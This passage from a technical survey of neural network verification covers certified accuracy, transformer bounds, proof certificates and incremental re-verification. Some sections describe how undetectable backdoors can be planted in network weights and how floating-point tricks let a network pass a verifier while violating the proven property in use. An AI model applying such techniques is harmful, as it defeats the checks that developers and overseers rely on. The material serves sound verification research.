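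One of the six classifies CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It labelled 83.54% of the test images correctly, and its certified accuracy at radius 2/255 was 66.04%. The difference is 1,750 images. The verifier ran out of time on 658 of them, and a slight alteration would change the label of the other 1,090 or so. A wider version of the network was more accurate, at 85.37%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.28%, and 1,433 checks ran out of time. At the larger radius of 8/255, both versions had ordinary accuracy below 58% and certified accuracy below 36%.

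Across all six models, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, using about 35 days of computing time without giving an answer. Certified accuracy predicts how often a proof would succeed on new images of the same kind, but each new image needs its own proof.

### Transformers

Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks because their attention layers multiply two lists of numbers that both depend on the input. The result scores how relevant one token, or piece of text, is to another. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on such products because it treats the two factors as unrelated. If q lies between −1 and 1, for example, then q × q lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two adjustable families of linear bounds for these products.

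The scores then pass through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive attention weights that add up to 1. (Unlike the weights θ, these change with every input.) *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much precision a verifier loses if it ignores that sum. Suppose it has found that three attention weights lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4, and it has to prove that the first is always the largest. From the ranges alone, the first two could both be 0.5. But the weights must add up to 1, and the lower limits already do, so the only possible values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest by 0.2.

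Text poses a further problem because a sentence can't change by a tiny amount. Researchers usually change the embeddings instead, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. At the radii of 0.001 to 0.002 that Zhang and colleagues often use, the changes cover only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified neighbourhood of a sentence contains no other sentence.

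The transformers in the competition were vision models with two or three layers and about 60% accuracy, and their designers had replaced one standard component with a simpler one. In the competition's text benchmark, a language model turns sentences into embeddings, and the verifier examines only the small, non-transformer classifier that takes them as input. The classifier might, for example, recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The verifier must show that the classifier's output is the same throughout a box that contains the embeddings of several rewordings of a sentence, but the embedding of another rewording may fall outside that box.

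Zhang and colleagues tested a much larger network, the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. They checked whether its next token stays the same under all small changes to the embeddings, and certified this for 20 of 50 samples at the largest changes tested. These results are not strict proofs, because the method treats the model as roughly linear near the input and only estimates the remaining error by sampling. It multiplies that estimate by a safety factor of 2. An earlier, smaller factor certified two samples for which an attack then changed the next token, but attacks found no counterexample with the factor of 2.

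Zhang and colleagues' strict proofs concern single parts of the model. Earlier research had identified two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer as detecting repeated names. For one of these heads, they proved that its main focus stays the same under changes of up to 0.0005 in all 60 sentences they tested, each containing a repeated name. For the other head, they could prove this in only one sentence.

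Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also work on GPT-2 one layer at a time, because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. They bound how much parts of the model differ from the simpler networks that researchers substitute for them to interpret the model. They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases. In those cases the next token is not robust to synonyms, so even a better verifier could not prove that it is. With ZonoGPT, presented in September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen try to design a kind of enclosure suited to larger GPT models.

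### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

The methods so far treat a network as arithmetic and don't use an explanation of how it solves its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to use such an explanation to shorten a proof. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and no ReLU layers, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The property to be proved was a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

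Running the model on every sequence gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. To reduce the computation, the researchers first worked out what the models had learned. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, so the largest number in the sequence usually gets most of the attention. The model then copies whatever it attends to.

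With this explanation, the proof only has to consider sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This is because several kinds of distracting number together can do no more harm than the worst kind alone. The shorter proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than the longer one, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Using more of the explanation reduces the number of operations to 2²¹, but lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 70.2%.

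The guarantee weakens because the explanation is only approximately true. The weights contain small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof has to cover the worst way they could combine. Gross and colleagues found that these errors can quickly grow from one component to the next until the bound is useless. In some of their shortest proofs, the bound was close to zero.

Each of their proofs combines a calculation that takes a model's weights and returns a number with a general theorem that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. After an update, the theorem still holds, so the developer only has to repeat the calculation. If the update changed the mechanism, the result would still be a true bound, but it might be too low to be useful. The bound also doesn't identify the inputs on which the model fails, so a model guaranteed to be 95% accurate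 could still fail in the dangerous cases.

Later work has extended the idea to other small models. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that a better explanation of networks trained on an algebraic task led to shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how a ReLU layer does its part of clock arithmetic, which earlier studies had not explained, and supports the explanation with a formal proof. Researchers would need automatic tools to explain models that nobody understands in such detail. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how a proof could "in principle" start from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features.

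### Limits on any verifier

Some obstacles would remain however good the engineering became. As mentioned in the first section, searching for a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. A competition benchmark based on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues shows why by turning logical formulas into networks. Each formula is made of clauses such as "A or not B or C". The inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ represent A, B and C, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) is 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. One output adds up the units for all the clauses, so it is 0 exactly when every clause holds.

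Setting every input to ½ would make all of these units 0, even if the formula has no solution. A second output rules this out by adding up x − ReLU(2x − 1), the expression from earlier, over all inputs. That sum is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. Proving that the two outputs are never both 0 is therefore the same as proving that the formula has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could quickly solve every such puzzle, and therefore every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The result doesn't imply that a particular trained network is hard to verify, and developers can train networks to be easier to verify.

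A different limit applies to a verifier that can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that such a verifier may have to test every input, because any input it skips could be the only violation. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. This argument needs no unproved assumption, but it doesn't apply to methods that read the weights or to sets of inputs structured enough that many can be checked together.

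*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows that backdoors can defeat even a verifier that reads the weights. The paper's first construction hides a backdoor only from people who can't see the weights. It adds a check for a digital signature to a network, and the network changes its answer if certain details of an input form a valid signature. Only the attacker has the secret key for making signatures. Anyone else who only queries the network would have to forge one to find a difference, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. Someone who can see the weights, however, might notice the checking circuit.

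The second construction hides the backdoor from people who have the weights and the training data. It works for simple networks in which the first layer is random and training sets only the rest. The attacker draws the "random" weights from a slightly different distribution, which contains a secret direction. Shifting any input a little in that direction changes the network's answer. Telling the two distributions apart would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

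The theorem also implies that any fast, sound verifier must fail to prove robustness for almost all clean networks of this kind. A sound verifier can never prove that the versions with a backdoor are robust, because every input to them has a close neighbour that gets a different answer. If a fast, sound verifier could often prove that the clean networks are robust, its results would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out.

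The theorem implies that an outsider who receives a finished network of the vulnerable kind can't efficiently rule out a backdoor, even with access to every weight. It doesn't apply to verifiers that may take exponential time, and it doesn't show that every backdoor in every type of network is undetectable. It also doesn't rule out training a network so that its robustness is easy to prove.

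## Can a proof about a network be checked independently?

When a verifier finds a counterexample, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on that input. No single input can confirm a "safe" result, so outsiders have to trust the verifier unless it also supplies a certificate they can check.

### How reliable are verifiers?

In the 2026 competition, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. Even so, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 results that Ladner and colleagues counted as either incorrect or lacking a counterexample. By the same count, nnenum gave 58 and the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave 1. The published totals combine the two kinds of failure, so they don't show how often a tool wrongly declared a network safe.

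The totals may also miss errors. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a wrong "safe" only if another tool finds a counterexample. For example, a tool called SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches near the most extreme ones, and reports "safe" if the range it finds doesn't break the property. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition still credited SobolBox with 204 safe verdicts and recorded only two errors.

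Some benchmarks check verifiers for bugs. SoundnessBench contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard searches have trouble finding, so a tool that answers "safe" on those tasks must be wrong. Such tests can expose a bug but can't show that there are none left.

Vibecheck, the AI-written runner-up that its developers call "vibe-coded", has no errors in the list. Proving that a verifier's code is correct is rarely practical. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, judge this close to infeasible for a mature verifier. But if a verifier supplies a certificate with each verdict, others can check the verdict regardless of who or what wrote the verifier. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require such certificates.

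### A proof tree with multipliers

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended the verifier Marabou to write certificates. They knew of no earlier verifier that could do this. Each certificate is a proof tree that records how Marabou split the problem into cases and gives evidence that each final case, or leaf, contains no counterexample.

The evidence relies on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear constraints. If a set of constraints has no solution, you can always multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get a plainly impossible result. For example, to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 in the small network with its original weights, the verifier shows that no input gives y ≥ 1.5. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is y = x₁ − x₂. The inputs also satisfy x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0. Multiplying both inequalities by 1 and adding them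 gives x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, so y ≤ 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5. The certificate for this leaf needs only the two multipliers, 1 and 1. Checking multipliers takes only a little arithmetic, even though finding them can take a long search.

Marabou has to derive the formula y = x₁ − x₂ as well. It starts from one equation for each sum in the network, where p and q are the sums inside units a and b:

x₁ − x₂ − p = 0
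x₂ − x₁ − q = 0
a + b − y = 0

Suppose Marabou splits on unit a. If a is on, then p ≥ 0 and a fourth equation holds, p − a = 0. Adding the first two equations gives −p − q = 0, so q is at most 0. Since b = ReLU(q), b is also at most 0. No linear equation can express the ReLU used in this last step, so the certificate stores the step as a lemma. The lemma consists of the multipliers for the linear part and the name of the ReLU rule Marabou applied.

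For the leaf itself, the certificate gives the multiplier 1 for the first, third and fourth equations and 0 for the second. The sum is

x₁ − x₂ + b − y = 0

Given x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 and y ≥ 1.5, the left-hand side is at most 1 − 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it can't equal 0. If unit a is off, then a = 0. The second equation gives q ≤ 1, and a lemma then gives b ≤ 1. The third equation alone now gives a contradiction, because a + b − y is at most 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The whole certificate therefore has one split, two lemmas and two leaves.

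The checker first confirms that the tree starts from the right equations and the right property. Since the equations contain the weights, a certificate for θ is not automatically valid for θ′. The checker then confirms that each split in the tree covers both states of a ReLU, that each lemma follows one of the permitted rules, and that the sum at each leaf is always negative. It doesn't need to search, and its arithmetic needs no division, which makes it less prone to rounding errors.

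On larger networks, Marabou may tighten thousands of bounds, each derived from earlier ones. Storing every step would take too much memory, so Marabou keeps only one list of multipliers for each current bound. The list can be used to derive that bound directly from the original bounds. When Marabou finds a tighter bound, it replaces the list.

### The size of the proofs

Isac and colleagues tried this on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision system, with four properties for each of its 45 networks. Marabou reported that 113 of the 180 combinations were safe. The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 of them. A rejected leaf doesn't necessarily contain a counterexample, because rounding errors in Marabou can make the multipliers wrong for a safe case. The researchers gave the 77 leaves to cvc5, a slower but more precise general-purpose solver, which proved each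 one safe in under 20 seconds. This confirmed all 113 results, although 16 of the certificates contained at least one faulty leaf.

Producing certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average. For these tests, the researchers turned off the bound-tightening steps for which Marabou couldn't yet record multipliers. Marabou also simplified each problem before it started recording, so the certificates don't cover that simplification.

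Proofs of safety can be far longer than counterexamples, because the number of cases can double with each split. A better proof format is unlikely to remove this difference entirely. If every safe ReLU network had a proof whose length grew polynomially with the size of the network, then NP would equal coNP. Most computer scientists expect that the two are not equal, but this has not been proved.

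Much of a typical certificate is unnecessary because Marabou stores lemmas before it is clear whether the proof will need them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step method for removing the unused ones. The first step starts from the sum at each leaf and traces back to the lemmas that supplied its bounds, then to the lemmas those depended on, and so on. Marabou can delete any lemma that this search doesn't reach.

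The second step works because a sum only has to be below zero to give a contradiction. In the small network, the sum for the case where a is on was at most −0.5. Without the lemma b ≤ 0, the best bound is b ≤ 1, which would raise the limit on the sum to +0.5, so the lemma has to stay. If the limit on y were 2.5 instead of 1.5, the sum would be at most −1.5 with the lemma and −0.5 without it. Both are below zero, so Marabou could drop the lemma.

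The table gives averages for the version of the method that also considers which deletions will make other lemmas unnecessary. An entry is one list of multipliers for a leaf or a lemma.

| Networks | Entries before | Entries after | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,000 | 53,100 | 66 s | 8.2 s |
| Control-loop certificates | 163,600 | 51,500 | 14 s | 2.8 s |
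| Wine classifier | 55,300 | 34,800 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Sentence classifiers | 55,100 | 10,100 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Digit classifier | 49,200 | 11,500 | 1,633 s | 365 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,500 | 8,000 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |

Proofs became 37–82% smaller and checking time fell by about 30–88%, but verification itself usually took 7–20% longer. For the digit classifier, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them, which took 1,278 seconds on average. The number of entries predicts checking time poorly because some entries involve many more equations than others.

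Smaller proofs also let Marabou finish more tasks. With 16 gigabytes, it originally ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu tasks and proved 82 safe. With the first step alone, it never ran out and proved 107 safe, although 29 tasks now hit the five-hour time limit.

All these networks are small. The certificate-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle only four competition benchmarks, and Isac and colleagues included them all. The largest network in their tests has seven layers of 250 units. Image classifiers with millions of weights, which α,β-CROWN can sometimes verify, are still far too large for these certificates.

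### Checking the checker

The first checker for Marabou was an ordinary C++ program that used rounded arithmetic, so it could have errors too. Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could prove statements about the same program they ran. Imandra also computes with exact numbers, which rules out rounding errors in the checker.

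Their central theorem, one direction of Farkas' lemma, is that the constraints have no solution if the multipliers produce an impossible sum. They didn't need the other direction, that suitable multipliers always exist, because the checker rejects any certificate with unsuitable ones. They also proved that a ReLU's on and off cases cover every possibility, and that each of Marabou's eight ReLU rules is valid. They left for later a single theorem stating that the property holds whenever the complete program accepts a certificate.

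The verified Imandra checker is much slower than the C++ one. On 90 safe tasks from a robot navigation benchmark, both checkers accepted every proof, but the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times longer. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make the checker easier to verify, so a faster version may be possible. At this speed, it would make sense to use the C++ checker routinely and the verified one only for the final version of a network.

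Komendantskaya expects the same problem with newer verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees. Turning their results into certificates will require checkers built on formal libraries of probability theory.

### Certificates for other verifiers

Marabou's certificates suit verifiers that solve linear constraints exactly. The leading tools in the competition mostly compute linear bounds instead. A checker for these tools would also have to confirm that the lines bounding each ReLU are valid. Isac and colleagues left this extension for future work.

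One alternative is to record less in the proof. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2026) proposes a format that doesn't depend on a particular verifier. The proof is a tree of the verifier's on–off choices, which many tools already track, and the checker has to settle each leaf itself. This makes proofs easier to produce, but it moves work from the verifier to the checker, which everyone has to trust.

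*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) deals with verifiers that first replace a network with a simpler one. It splits the certificate into two proofs. One shows that the simpler network has the property, and existing tools can produce this proof. The other shows that the simpler network allows for everything the original can do, and the paper proposes a first method for proving this.

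### Certificates for transformer blocks

None of these proofs covers a whole language model. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) handles larger models by certifying something weaker. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which takes a list of numbers for every token and passes on an altered list. BlockCert copies a block into a simple, explicit program and measures how closely the copy reproduces the original's output.

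The certificate contains these measurements and cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the files. An outsider can confirm that the files match their fingerprints, run the copy again on the recorded data and compare the results. A block usually passes if the copy is within 0.01 of the original for at least 94% of tokens and hardly affects the model's predictions. Andric applied the method to all 22 blocks of TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion weights. On the harder test set, which had ten prompts and 251 tokens in total, a model made entirely of copied blocks predicted text almost exactly as well as the original. This result is modest because the copies have the same weights as the original blocks and can differ only in details of the calculation.

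A theorem, which Andric proved in the proof-checking language Lean, connects the blocks to the whole model. It assumes that the copy of block i differs from the original by at most εᵢ on every possible input. It also assumes that no block magnifies the difference between two inputs by more than a factor Lᵢ. For a model with three blocks, the final outputs then differ by at most

ε₁L₂L₃ + ε₂L₃ + ε₃

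because the later blocks can magnify earlier errors.

The theorem holds for any model that meets its assumptions, but nobody has proved that TinyLlama meets them. The values of ε are the largest errors on the recorded prompts, and another prompt might produce a larger one. Andric also calculated upper bounds on the magnification factors for five of the 22 blocks, partly with a method that covers only a limited region of inputs. These bounds ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. If all 22 blocks had a factor of 160,000, the theorem would guarantee only that an error in the first block grows by no more than a factor of about 10¹⁰⁹. The largest error measured anywhere in the copied model was about 2. Andric therefore describes the certificates as "replayable, hash-tied empirical summaries" and distinguishes them from formal proofs.

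BlockCert can also document an edit. In one test, Andric reduced the output of one part of TinyLlama's block 15 to a third of its original size. By a simple keyword test, the edited model refused 3 of 12 harmful requests, up from none, and still answered all 12 harmless ones. On the recorded prompts, the edit changed the block's output by at most 4.3 and the model's final internal state by at most 42. The certificate lets others confirm these figures, but it guarantees nothing about other prompts.

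### The arithmetic that actually runs

Even a perfect checker for Marabou's proofs would only confirm a statement about exact real numbers, whereas the network in use rounds its results. Isac and colleagues note that verifiers generally assume an ideal mathematical version of the network. The difference is often harmless. For example, after the update to the small network, float32 rounding changes y by less than a millionth, while the largest output is 0.4 below the limit.

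Someone who wants to mislead a verifier can make rounding matter much more. Suppose a supplier adds a unit to the small network that computes d = 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, and then adds 2 × ReLU(1 − d) to the output. In exact arithmetic d is 1, so the extra term is 0 and the property y ≤ 1.5 still has a valid proof. But a machine that uses float32 and adds from left to right gets d = 0, so the extra term is 2 and the network breaks the limit on every input. A machine that subtracts before adding the 1 gets d = 1, so testing on that machine would not reveal the problem.

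*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) turns this idea into an attack on existing verifiers. Its adversarial networks fooled every verifier tested by detecting the precision or order of the arithmetic and changing their behaviour accordingly. The paper also proves that a common safeguard, rounding all lower bounds down and all upper bounds up, is insufficient. The resulting bounds are certain to enclose the exact output, but the deployed network's output may still lie outside them. Jia and Rinard had already shown in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that rounding can also undermine proofs about networks that were not designed to deceive a verifier. They found inputs that violated robustness claims made by a complete verifier.

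Rounding complicates counterexamples too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of violating the property, so a proof from one tool and a counterexample from another could both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers ran every proposed counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample couldn't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict on such borderline inputs may still change with the software or hardware.

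Using exact arithmetic in the checker, as in Imandra, prevents the verifier's rounding errors from producing a false proof. It doesn't address rounding in the network itself, and the checker would rightly accept a proof about the network with the extra unit.

To cover that rounding, a verifier can analyse the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats networks as C programs and gives them to general software verifiers, which model each rounded operation. The eight tools solved only about 11% of the tasks correctly on average, and around 3% of verdicts were wrong. The approach targets the right problem, but the tools are not yet dependable enough, and they too would need to supply certificates. The written networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified avoided this problem because their weights were simple enough to rule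 out rounding or to bound it tightly.

A third response is to prove that the verifier's bounding rules are correct, such as the straight-line upper bound on ReLU from the previous section. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) translates these rules into logical formulas that a solver can prove automatically for networks of any shape. The proof of a rule doesn't depend on particular weights, so it remains valid after every update. However, it doesn't show that a programmer implemented the rule correctly or that rounding in the deployed network is harmless.

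## Can the old network's proof be reused for the new one?

Incremental verification starts from the old network's proof tree. The verifier keeps the tree's cases and computes new bounds for each one with the new weights. It splits a case further only if the new bounds are too loose to settle it.

### Old cases, new bounds

The proof tree for the small network has a single split, on whether unit a is on or off. After the fine-tuning step, unit a computes ReLU(1.1x₁ − x₂), and the verifier bounds the same two cases again:

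- If a is on, then x₂ ≤ 1.1x₁. The value of a is at most 1.1, and x₂ − x₁ is at most 0.1x₁, so b is at most 0.1. Together, y ≤ 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.
- If a is off, then y = b, which is at most 1.

Both bounds are below 1.5, so the old tree proves the property for the new network.

The numbers in the old certificate can't be reused this way. The certificate contains the lemma that b is 0 whenever a is on, which is now false because at (0.8, 0.85), a is 0.03 and b is 0.05. The old Farkas multipliers don't work either, because both were 1 and a bound on 1.1x₁ − x₂ requires a multiplier of 1.1 for x₁ ≤ 1. The tree-only proofs that Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer proposed would be easier to reuse, because they contain no numbers that depend on the weights.

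A larger update may require more splitting. If the coefficient rises to 1.3, the same reasoning for the case where a is on gives only y ≤ 1.3 + 0.3 = 1.6. This bound is above the limit even though the property still holds, so the verifier splits the case on unit b. If b is off, y is 1.3x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.3. If b is on, y is 0.3x₁, which is at most 0.3. If the coefficient rises to 1.6, the property no longer holds, so splitting can't prove it, and the verifier finds the counterexample (1, 0).

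Reusing the old tree can't lead to a false proof. Every unit is either on or off whatever the weights are, so the old cases cover all inputs to any network with the same arrangement of units, and the verifier checks every case again. Ugare and colleagues prove that their version of the method is both sound and complete. A complete verifier could eventually prove any true property without the old tree, so reuse can only change how long the proof takes. A tree from a very different network would waste time, but the result would be just as reliable.

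Starting from the old leaves also saves only a limited amount of time. A tree with n leaves has n − 1 other nodes, each of which the verifier had to bound before splitting. If the new network needs exactly the same tree, skipping those nodes saves just under half of the bounding steps.

### Removing splits that didn't help

IVAN, the tool that Ugare and colleagues built, saves more work by simplifying the old tree first. It scores each split by how much the bound improved in each of the two resulting cases, using the smaller improvement. If the score is below a threshold, IVAN removes the split. It keeps the branch whose bound improved less, since this branch most resembles the undivided case, and discards the other. The simplified tree still covers all inputs because every remaining split has both an "on" and an "off" branch. In an example with four units, verification takes 9 bounding steps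 from scratch, 5 from the old leaves, and 3 from the simplified tree.

IVAN also uses the scores to choose new splits. Verifiers normally estimate how useful it would be to split on each unit. IVAN combines this estimate with the unit's average score in the old proof:

new estimate = α × usual estimate + (1 − α) × (average score − θ)

Here θ is the threshold for removing splits, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the usual estimate gets.

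Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on ACAS Xu and on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Most updates were quantisations, which round the weights to save memory. A 16-bit weight can have 65,536 values, and an 8-bit weight only 256. The researchers also tried random changes to every weight. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than verification from scratch, so a number below 1 means it was slower.

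| Network | Units | 16-bit | 8-bit | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, large | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
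| ACAS Xu | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |

The gain shrinks as the weights change more, and it disappears for almost every network when they change by 10%. The old splits then fit the new network poorly, so IVAN takes time to check cases that a fresh search would avoid.

Most of the time saved came from hard tasks. In the best case, on the small MNIST network with 16-bit weights, simplification reduced the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. On 83 other tasks for that network, IVAN was less than 1.2 times as fast as verifying from scratch, but those tasks took only 16 seconds in total. IVAN also finished up to four tasks per network that timed out when verified from scratch.

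If an update changes only the last layer, a formula can show in advance that the old tree will still work. In the small network, the last layer adds a and b, each with weight 1. In each case one unit is 0 and the other is at most 1, so the vector (a, b) has length at most 1. If the two weights change by e₁ and e₂, the output therefore changes by at most √(e₁² + e₂²). The old proof gave y ≤ 1, which is 0.5 below the limit, so the old tree still works if √(e₁² + e₂²) is at most 0.5, for example if the weights become 1.3 and 1.4. The formula doesn't cover the fine-tuning step, which changed the first layer. Ugare and colleagues have no such formula for changes to several layers.

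### Reusing the work of a constraint solver

Marabou is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, meaning it combines logical choices, such as on or off, with arithmetic. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) adapts Marabou to reuse earlier work after the weights change.

Their tool, DeepInc, visits each leaf of the old tree and rebuilds the equation that led to a contradiction there. For the case where a is on, the old equation was x₁ − x₂ + b − y = 0. With the new weight it becomes

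1.1x₁ − x₂ + b − y = 0

DeepInc also recalculates the bounds on the variables, which gives b ≤ 0.1. A violation would need y ≥ 1.5, so the left-hand side is at most 1.1 − 0 + 0.1 − 1.5 = −0.3 and can't equal 0. The contradiction remains. If it had disappeared, DeepInc would have continued the search from that leaf. Yang and colleagues found that rebuilding the exact equation rarely helped. In their experiments they skipped this step and kept only the old cases, with new bounds.

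The DeepInc experiments covered seven properties on five of the ACAS Xu networks, with some or all of the weights changed at random by up to 5%. DeepInc was faster than Marabou in 81% of cases and took half as long in total. In tasks where the old network was safe, the new bounds immediately settled 85–89% of the old proof's leaves, and this share barely depended on the size of the change. These networks have only 300 units each, so the result may not extend to the larger classifiers on which IVAN lost its advantage.

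DeepInc was 61% faster than Marabou when the property held and about 40 times faster when it didn't. The new network's counterexample was often in the same case as the old network's, and DeepInc checks that case first. Whenever DeepInc was slower at finding a counterexample, the counterexample was in a different case from the old network's.

In these tests, none of the changes to a network affected whether a property held. The experiments therefore don't show how DeepInc performs when an update makes a safe network unsafe, which is what a developer most needs to detect.

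### Checking the riskiest cases first

In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the old tree to decide which cases to check first. Their tool, Olive, gives priority to leaves deep in the tree and leaves where the old bound only just proved the property. At a deep leaf, more units have a fixed state, so the bounds are more exact and a suspected violation is more likely to be real. Where the old margin was small, a slight change to the weights could make a safe case unsafe.

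In a small example on the Olive project page, one leaf of the old proof had a margin of only 0.5, less than the other leaves at the same depth. On a modified network, Olive checks this leaf first and finds a counterexample, whereas IVAN finds it on its third attempt.

The order matters only when there is a counterexample, because the search can stop as soon as the verifier finds it, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every case. Tests on 1,445 tasks fit this explanation. The tasks used 15 quantised or pruned versions of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers (pruning sets some weights to zero). Olive was clearly faster than IVAN on tasks with a counterexample and about equally fast on the rest. One version of Olive always follows the ranking, while another sometimes tries lower-ranked cases because the update may have made the old tree a poor guide. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration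 for Neural Network Verification* (2025) applies the same kind of ranking to verification from scratch.

### How realistic are the updates?

None of the speed comparisons for IVAN, DeepInc or Olive used ordinary fine-tuning. In the closest experiment, Yang and colleagues repaired five ACAS Xu networks that violated a property. They retrained each network by gradient descent, allowed each weight to change by at most 1%, 3% or 5%, and used DeepInc to check whether the repair had worked. They didn't report how much time DeepInc saved compared with a fresh proof.

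Fine-tuning could make the old tree useless with smaller weight changes than tests with random changes suggest. Ugare and colleagues argue that even a random change of 2% to every weight affects a network more than quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning usually does, which would mean that IVAN should still help after fine-tuning. But random changes partly cancel out, while gradient steps change the weights in a coordinated way. Suppose a unit adds up 100 inputs that all equal 1, each with a weight of 1. Random changes of up to 2% typically shift the sum by about 0.12, while raising every weight by 2% shifts it by 2.

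### Proof templates

A verifier can also reuse the region of values it has computed at an intermediate layer of a network. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, call such a region a template if the verifier has proved that every point in it leads to a safe output. For any later task, the verifier computes bounds up to that layer, and if they lie inside the template, the proof is finished.

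In the small network, one template could be "a is at most 1.2 and b is at most 0.3", because the output is then at most 1.5. For inputs with x₁ between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.1, a is at most 1 before the update and at most 1.1 after it, and b is 0 both times, so the template covers these inputs before and after the update. The template remains valid because the update didn't change the last layer. If another update changed the output to a + 2b, the template would allow outputs up to 1.8, and the verifier would have to shrink the template. In general, changing the layers before a template affects which tasks it covers, and changing the layers after it requires the verifier to prove the template again.

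Templates can cover tasks whose inputs look quite different. Fischer and colleagues first proved that an MNIST classifier was robust when every pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then allowed arbitrary changes to a patch of 2 × 2 pixels. Pixels in the patch can change by far more than 0.1, so the second set of images isn't part of the first. Even so, the region for the second task was inside the region for the first in 61% of cases after one layer and in 83% after five. One reason is that a network's later layers respond similarly to images that mean the same thing.

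FANC, an earlier tool by Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), adapts one network's templates for use on approximate versions of it, such as quantised ones. It works with incomplete verifiers and only for certain properties, such as robustness to altered patches, rotations or a few changed pixels.

### When templates stop helping

Das and colleagues studied when templates save time. They compare the cost of creating and searching templates with the cost of the layers that a match lets the verifier skip. For a network with L layers of equal cost, a template after layer k, and a share ρ of tasks that match it, the speedup is

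1 / (1 + overhead − ρ(L − k)/L)

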